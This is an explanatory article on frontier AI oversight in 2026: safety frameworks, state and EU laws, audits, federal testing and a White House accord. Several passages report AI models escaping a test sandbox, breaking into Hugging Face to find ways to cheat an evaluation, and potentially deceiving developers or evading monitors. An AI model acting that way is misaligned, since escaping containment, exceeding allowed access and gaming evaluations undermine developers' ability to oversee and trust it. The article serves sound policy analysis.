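# Updating Safety Requirements and Government Audits for Frontier AI

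## What are updating safety requirements and government audits?

Updating safety requirements and government audits are two proposed ways to oversee the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An updating requirement is a legal safety duty that a regulator or other authority can revise, on a set schedule or after a set event, without the legislature passing a new law. An audit is an outsider's systematic check of a company's systems, practices and claims against stated criteria. In a government audit, the outsider is a public official or a private firm working under public authority. Both proposals respond to the complaint that AI companies mostly write their own safety rules and mostly decide for themselves whether they have kept them.

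OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, provided an example in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking. It paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the highest level for hacking and that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release.

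Outside testers took part, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged them. An advisory group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. None of this implies bad faith. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one form of training, a longer hold on the company's largest planned run, and new monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But readers outside the company have no good way to tell whether it weighed a decision carefully or reached the conclusion that suited it.

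### Frontier models and safety frameworks

Astra is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier by ability and includes any system no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers often use the amount of computation used in training instead, partly because it is easier to establish. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

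The *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes the dangers it tests for, the test results that would lead it to act, and the actions it would take. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found that twelve companies had such a framework. Nine set capability thresholds, eight named conditions for halting development, and all twelve had a policy on revising the framework.

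The threshold that Astra crossed has the typical form. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI is then supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes the danger in fairly specific terms but gives almost no detail about the remedy, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also points out. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still working on the rewrite when the question arose with Astra.

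Some of the danger arises before the public can use a model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether before a release or without one. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure environment during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A rule that took effect only at release would not have covered this incident.

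### Voluntary commitments, fixed rules and updating requirements

A developer can drop a voluntary safety commitment whenever it wants. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped the pledge from its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported one executive's reasoning that unilateral promises made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy by the end of May, according to its own list.

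OpenAI had loosened its own promises a year earlier. It had once promised not to release any model above "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported, but the new text let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to announce the change, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Some of these revisions may well have been sensible, but the companies didn't need anyone else's agreement to make them.

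Fixed rules have the opposite weakness. A statute that covers models trained with 10²⁶ operations keeps that threshold until the legislature amends it, even as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. An updating requirement is still legally binding, but a body that can act faster than the legislature sets the details. In ARI's version, every developer's framework must meet federal minimum standards. The regulator resets those standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on the companies' own practice, government analysis, independent research and the findings of earlier audits. It may loosen particular technical requirements as the science improves, but it may not reduce the margin of safety.

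California's SB 53, one of several laws already in force, falls in between. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes their promises binding, but they still write those promises and may change them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed up the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

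### What an audit is

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that establish different things. An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. For example, OpenAI evaluated Astra by setting it against a hardened web browser, and the model built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. An auditor might repeat that test, but would also ask whether it was hard enough, whether the company reported every result, and whether it then did what it had promised. ARI wants both evaluations and audits because each catches problems the other misses. Testing can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while reviewing records can reveal that the developer never ran the test.

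An inspection is narrower than an audit. An inspector examines a particular place, record or piece of equipment at a particular time, for example to check whether the barriers between a training cluster and the internet are working that day. An auditor may use several inspections to reach a general conclusion. Certification is a statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It may follow an audit, and companies often seek it voluntarily.

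A licence is government permission that a company needs before it may carry out an activity. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider one licence for releasing a model, based on drug approval, and another for developing it, based on the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. An audit does not itself permit or forbid anything, but a regulator can attach consequences to the result. How much anyone should rely on that result depends on its assurance level, the stated degree of confidence behind it.

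Audits also differ in what they check. A compliance audit checks whether a developer does what its framework or the law demands, while an adequacy audit checks whether the framework itself is good enough. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. If an auditor had visited in June and found the monitors working wherever the company's plan called for them, OpenAI would have passed a compliance audit. Judging by OpenAI's own account of what it had to change, it would have failed an adequacy audit, because the plan left room for a model with hacking skills and access to tools to work unmonitored. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company extended monitoring to all such training and evaluation runs for its more capable models.

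ARI would eventually let accredited private firms take over some of the compliance work. It would never delegate the judgment of whether a framework is adequate, because it sees that judgment as partly deciding what the next standard should be.

### The argument for combining them

The case for having both remedies rests on three premises, and each needs some qualification.

Rules that set specific tests and thresholds go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking. By February 2026 it was treating a model as "High" in hacking, one level below Critical, and by September it had a model at the Critical level. A legislature that had based a law on the April 2025 assessment would have had less than a year and a half to amend it before that happened. A general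 duty to take reasonable care hardly goes out of date, but it gives developers little guidance until a court has interpreted it, probably after some harm has occurred.

Without audits, outsiders have to trust a developer's word that it followed the rules, and they could not settle a dispute over the February model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against rogue behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, and called its own wording "ambiguous". The framework's table mentions autonomy beside the description of the risk but not in the list of safeguards, so the text gave some support to both readings. OpenAI also told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. Yet it admitted that it had no definitive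 test for such autonomy, and it had relied on proxy tests and internal expert judgment to conclude that the model lacked it. An auditor with access to the results could at least have checked how well they supported that conclusion.

Publication, whistleblowers and lawsuits also keep companies honest to a degree. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication is not enough on its own, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also point out that a company deciding whether its system is too risky to release has a conflict of interest, because it is also competing on speed.

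To judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, auditors need a standard written by someone other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues say their own proposal depends on a meaningful set of safety and security standards and strong incentives to comply. Without an outside standard, an auditor can still verify factual claims, such as how much computation a training run used, and check whether a developer follows its own framework, but can offer only a personal opinion on whether that framework is adequate.

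If the premises hold, the remedies support each other, and the regulator can use audit findings to decide which standards to revise next. This does not mean that government employees must do the auditing. Brundage and colleagues favour an industry of private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise and agility.

### The objection that binding rules are premature

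Someone who accepts that frontier models are dangerous can still oppose binding rules for now, arguing that nobody can yet measure the danger well enough to legislate about it. Anderljung and colleagues favour regulation but acknowledge much of this concern. They warn that premature rules could become hard to change and burden research, including safety research, and that a regulator without enough expertise could fall under the influence of the industry it supervises. In 2023, they saw no robust, comprehensive set of evaluation methods on which to base standards.

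Part of that gap remains. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because of a "nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess frontier risk. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking only as a precaution, and acknowledged in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence for that rating. A law based on a poor test could be worse than no law, because developers would prepare for the test and auditors would report passes that meant little.

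Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter duties could also reduce competition by creating a "moat" around established firms, because smaller ones would struggle with the cost. He added that the protections might still be necessary. ARI's spending threshold would exempt most small companies, but not a new one that grows quickly.

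Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulators should update the requirements regularly and that governments should invest early in better evaluations. Regular updates address the concern that rules will become outdated, but they help much less with bad measurement, since a regulator can revise a meaningless number every year. Bad measurement is therefore a stronger objection to a numerical limit on autonomy, which depends on mature science, than to some other requirements. Regulators can check whether monitors were running, or whether a company carried out the tests it promised, without mature science.

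Hacking now falls somewhere in the middle, because a working attack on a hardened browser is fairly direct evidence of ability, but the strength of the safeguards is harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator can't determine from those figures what percentage would be enough.

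### From 2023 to 2026

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed three building blocks: a process for setting and continually updating safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to enforce the standards. Audits, by regulators or third parties, were part of the second and third. The paper treated the danger as still to come, because the models then in use did not yet appear able to threaten public safety on a severe scale.

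AI companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, before laws required them. By METR's count, sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to GovAI, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

In 2026 some developers began asking for more regulation. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to require monitoring of models while companies are still training and testing them. OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls on governments to strengthen rules "as capabilities evolve" and to support independent assessments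 of frontier developers. ARI proposes that federal examiners decide whether each developer's framework is good enough.

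## What rules and audits apply to frontier developers today?

As of December 2026, no American official does the job that ARI wants to give federal examiners. The binding US rules on frontier models come from three states. Only California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government relies on voluntary testing and on promises that developers signed at the White House. The European Union (EU) goes further with its AI Act, which binds any company that puts a frontier model on the European market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines.

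### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about each release.

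The laws deal only with catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that stole modest sums from thousands of people would not meet this definition unless the total from one incident passed $1 billion.

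California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A large developer must publish, follow and annually update a safety framework, and report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Those reports cover internal deployment and are not public. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses how far outsiders took part. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

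SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish any material change to its framework, along with a justification. No official has to approve the new text, so California law allowed OpenAI to rewrite its framework in August.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. California legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue under these laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

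The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also required outside evaluation, but the legislature dropped the requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law and set a starting date of 1 January 2027. A few of its terms are stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and keep a current filing with the state about their ownership and business, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services is responsible for the law and can write rules under it.

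Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party to check its compliance every year. A company that first passes the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

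The Illinois statute delays the duty to write, publish and follow a framework until 1 January 2028. The audit requirement is also delayed, and MultiState describes it as the only exception in an act that mostly takes effect in 2027. During 2027, Illinois will collect incident reports, due within 72 hours, along with company disclosure statements, transparency reports and summaries of the risk from internal deployment. The delay to the framework duty probably matters little in practice, since California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

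Under the Illinois act, the auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needs. In a report signed by the lead auditor, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", list and explain material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

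This is a compliance audit. An auditor may find that a company ignored its own threshold for biological weapons, and the attorney general could act on that finding. But the act contains no outside standard the auditor could use to show that the threshold itself was much too high. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds and how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but it can choose both methods.

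The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it first appears. Illinois recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

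California uses nearly the same list. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July fell into none of these categories. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The last category would have depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much more dangerous their behaviour showed them to be. A state official might have disagreed, but the law leaves the first judgment to the company. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a draft federal bill would remove the requirement that harm actually occur, though it would leave out the category for deception.

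### The European Union

CSIS concludes that EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on those "with systemic risk", meaning roughly those whose abilities match the most advanced models and whose failures could do harm across the European market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies, which is a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the EU threshold or of learning that it will.

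Article 55 of the act contains the main duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also track serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Article 55 directly requires companies to mitigate risk, whereas the state laws largely require them to describe their approach to risk and follow it.

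A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these short duties in practice and is easier to change than the act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another adequate way of complying. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sends its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It also sends a report on each model, normally by the time of release, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

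CSIS notes that the act does not mandate third-party evaluation, which was as controversial in Europe as in the United States. But signatories to the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searched early and found no one suitable. The second exception may be realistic while few qualified evaluators exist, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators reduces outside checking. The code only requires evaluators to test the model, whereas Illinois will require an audit of the whole company.

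The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act mainly concerned AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, and did not change these dates.

Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If it still cannot tell whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide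 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

Because Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to actually mitigate risks, the Commission has a legal basis for auditing whether their safeguards are adequate. An Illinois auditor has less authority to judge this. Illinois will require an annual audit of limited scope. The Commission can examine a company in much more depth, but the act sets no schedule for this, and the Commission may choose not to do it at all.

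### Federal testing in the United States

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. CSIS reports that the White House, which had been working to remove AI rules, then briefly considered requiring government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe".

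The executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to certain frontier models before public release, so that officials can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. It also told the Treasury and two security agencies to form a voluntary clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). President Joe Biden's 2023 order had required companies to share safety test results, and Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but told the Associated Press that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

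The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that develops AI standards, does much of the testing of frontier models. By June it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, in addition to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are evaluations rather than audits, so they do not establish whether the developer followed its framework.

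Calling such a review "voluntary" can also be misleading, because companies may feel they have to take part. According to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens. A developer that saw this happen has a strong reason to let officials test its next model, and to wait if they ask for more time. But if officials keep their criteria private, the developer can't know what result would clear the model, and outsiders can't tell whether a delay reflects a real danger or whether a rival would have been treated the same way.

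Several members of Congress want to put more of this into law. One proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license private auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text is one page long, with the signatures on a second page.

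It contains four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in order:

1. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
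2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

As written, these commitments cover something the state laws handle poorly. The first applies while a model is still in training and covers the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in, whether or not anybody is hurt. Having three groups check the people who run the controls is also sensible if each group is independent and has the information it needs.

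But the accord creates no legal duty, though its text mentions that laws or regulations might follow one day. Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also doubted how much an outsider could do, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

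It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, as quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

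A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum internal standards that the auditor will apply, which is a little odd. An auditor hired that early could help improve the standards, but might then assess controls it had helped design. The auditor's job is also somewhat unclear. In September it was to assess whether the controls worked, but the December statement described someone hired "to monitor model safety", which could mean little more than testing models. Several of these companies already pay outsiders to do that.

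Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the audits have no completion date. A company could meet the December deadline for its auditor just by signing a contract. The four commitments do not include publishing the auditor's findings, and the accord sets no penalty for a bad report. The commitments also do not specify who counts as a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this kind of gap a "giant loophole", though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter requirements.

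State law might give the promises some indirect legal force. California and Illinois both prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one could violate those provisions, but a company that commissioned a superficial audit and described it accurately probably would not.

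### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, and try to break developers' safeguards. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and later published their findings.

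The institute has technical knowledge that few regulators have, but it depends on companies agreeing to give it access. It was set up without a legal power to demand a model or block its release. It can use its findings to persuade a developer to fix a weakness, and it gives ministers an independent view of what the technology can do. Its findings do not determine whether a company has met a legal standard.

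China requires companies to go through a government review before they launch. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if the service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers the main chatbots. The company tests its own model first, and local officials then test it with questions before accepting the filing.

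The technical standard behind the process is unusually specific. It requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and another set of questions the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in that second set, and no more than 5% of those in a separate set it should answer. Officials can check numbers like these quickly and repeat the test later.

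Much of this testing concerns political content, discrimination, privacy and other problems with a model's answers to the public. Officials would learn little from it about whether a model could escape a test environment. The measures also exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they would miss most of the risks of internal deployment. China shows that a government can make release depend on a test it oversees, though its tests reflect different priorities from the American and European rules.

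The table below sets the regimes side by side as they stand in December 2026.

| Regime | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer, on topics the statute lists | The attorney general; no required audit | Yes. The developer must follow its own framework; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The developer, on topics the statute lists; a state office can add rules | The state office and the attorney general; no required audit | Yes. Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
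| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | The developer, on topics the statute lists | A private auditor every year; the attorney general | The duties bind, but a bad audit brings no automatic penalty |
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026) | EU legislators, with detail in the code of practice | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Yes. Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can require withdrawal |
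| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Independent experts drafted it; developers set their own risk thresholds within it | The developer, outside evaluators with exceptions, and the AI Office | Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties bind |
| US pre-release testing | CAISI and other federal agencies | Federal testers | No, though export controls can restrict access separately |
| White House accord | The signatories | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee | No |
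| UK AI Security Institute | The institute chooses its tests | The institute, with access from the developer | No |
| China's filing rules | The Cyberspace Administration and national standards bodies | The developer first, then officials | Yes. A covered service needs to complete the process before public launch |

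## How can a safety rule be written to keep up with the technology?

China's filing standard sets fixed question counts and refusal rates, which makes it easy to check, but it will probably need changing sooner than Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which leaves the methods open. Anyone drafting a safety rule has to trade precision against durability, and there are at least six techniques for doing so.

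Suppose a legislature wants developers to test every frontier model for dangerous hacking ability before deploying it. Each technique would produce a different legal text, and a company could comply with one while breaking another.

### Naming the test or naming the result

A prescriptive rule names a particular test or control. For frontier AI, it might read, "Before deploying a frontier model, the developer shall run Cybench and report the score." Cybench is a set of hacking challenges that researchers published in 2024. Under this rule, everyone knows what the law requires, a small company can comply without a lawyer, and a regulator can prove a breach by showing that the score is missing.

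Naming the test isn't enough, though. Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them process more text while working. A developer could therefore satisfy the draft by running Cybench with a low limit on text and reporting a reassuringly low score. The legislature could specify the limit, the tools and the number of attempts, but each of those details can also go out of date. Prescriptive rules about controls may last longer. A duty to monitor every training run in which a model uses tools stays useful as models improve, at least until they learn to evade the monitor.

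An outcome rule states the required result and lets the developer choose the test, but the developer must be able to defend that choice. Such a rule might read, "Before deploying a frontier model, the developer shall establish whether it can carry out damaging cyberattacks without expert help." Aviation regulators call such rules performance-based.

Defining the result is the hard part. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, sets the threshold at a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. That definition doesn't depend on any one benchmark, so a developer can replace old challenges with new ones of the same length. But somebody has to time human experts on the new challenges, and a regulator who suspects the developer chose easy ones needs enough expertise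 to show it.

A legislature could also prohibit the harm itself, for example by penalising a developer whose model breaks into someone else's computers. A break-in would be easier to prove than inadequate testing, but the regulator could act only after it had happened.

### Reasonable care and the state of the art

A general duty is broader still: "The developer shall take reasonable care to test its models for dangerous hacking ability." American developers may already owe something like this under negligence law, which lets people sue over injuries caused by carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that negligence law gives voluntary AI standards legal force. A court deciding whether a developer acted reasonably could consider the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

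Industry custom would not necessarily protect the developer. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found that the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver had breached the duty of care, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped an inexpensive and informative hacking test could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

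The argument is plausible, but Kierans and colleagues claim only "potential legal weight" for the NIST framework. Negligence law is also a poor way to make companies test, because someone usually has to suffer harm, sue, and show that the carelessness caused the harm. The victim of a cyberattack would need to trace it to a particular model and then show that proper testing would have led the developer to prevent it. A statute could let a regulator sue over careless testing even if no one was harmed, though the standard would remain vague.

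A duty to use the state of the art is stricter. Signatories to the EU code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The code, as quoted by METR, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

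This kind of duty becomes more demanding whenever someone publishes a better test, even if the law isn't amended. But it may discourage publication, because a company that reveals a better method raises its own legal standard. Experts can also disagree about where the forefront is, especially when the best methods are only a few months old.

### Holding developers to their own frameworks

A fourth technique, used in California's SB 53, is to require developers to write their own safety frameworks and follow them. A rule of this kind for hacking would read: "The developer shall publish a framework describing how it tests for dangerous hacking ability, and shall comply with it." The developer's staff, who best understand the models, choose the tests and can change them in days.

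The weakness of this approach is that it encourages companies to make vague promises. If a company promises to run a named test with a stated budget, the attorney general can easily prove a breach. A breach is harder to prove if the company promises only "appropriate evaluations", so lawyers will tend to prefer that wording. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, including how it defines its thresholds, but sets no minimum level of detail.

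ARI would have legislatures require each developer's safety framework to explain why its testing methods are sufficient and to state the thresholds for action in terms of model behaviour or test results. That would stop a developer from satisfying the law with general assurances, though someone would still have to judge whether the explanation was good enough.

### Technical standards and codes of practice

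A statute can also refer to a technical standard that engineers and other specialists have written. It can name a dated version ("the 2026 edition") or whatever version is current ("as amended from time to time"). With a dated version, companies and courts know exactly what the law requires, and the legislature has approved it. But when the specialists improve the standard, the old version still applies until the law is updated. Referring to the current version avoids that delay, but it lets a standards body change companies' legal duties without a vote by the legislature. If employees of the largest developers dominate the committee that writes the standard, they could weaken the requirements for their own companies.

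SB 53 offers a compromise, for incident reporting only, by letting developers choose to meet designated federal standards instead of the state's. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions. A legislature could treat a hacking-test standard the same way, accepting new editions but allowing a regulator to reject one that lowered the requirements.

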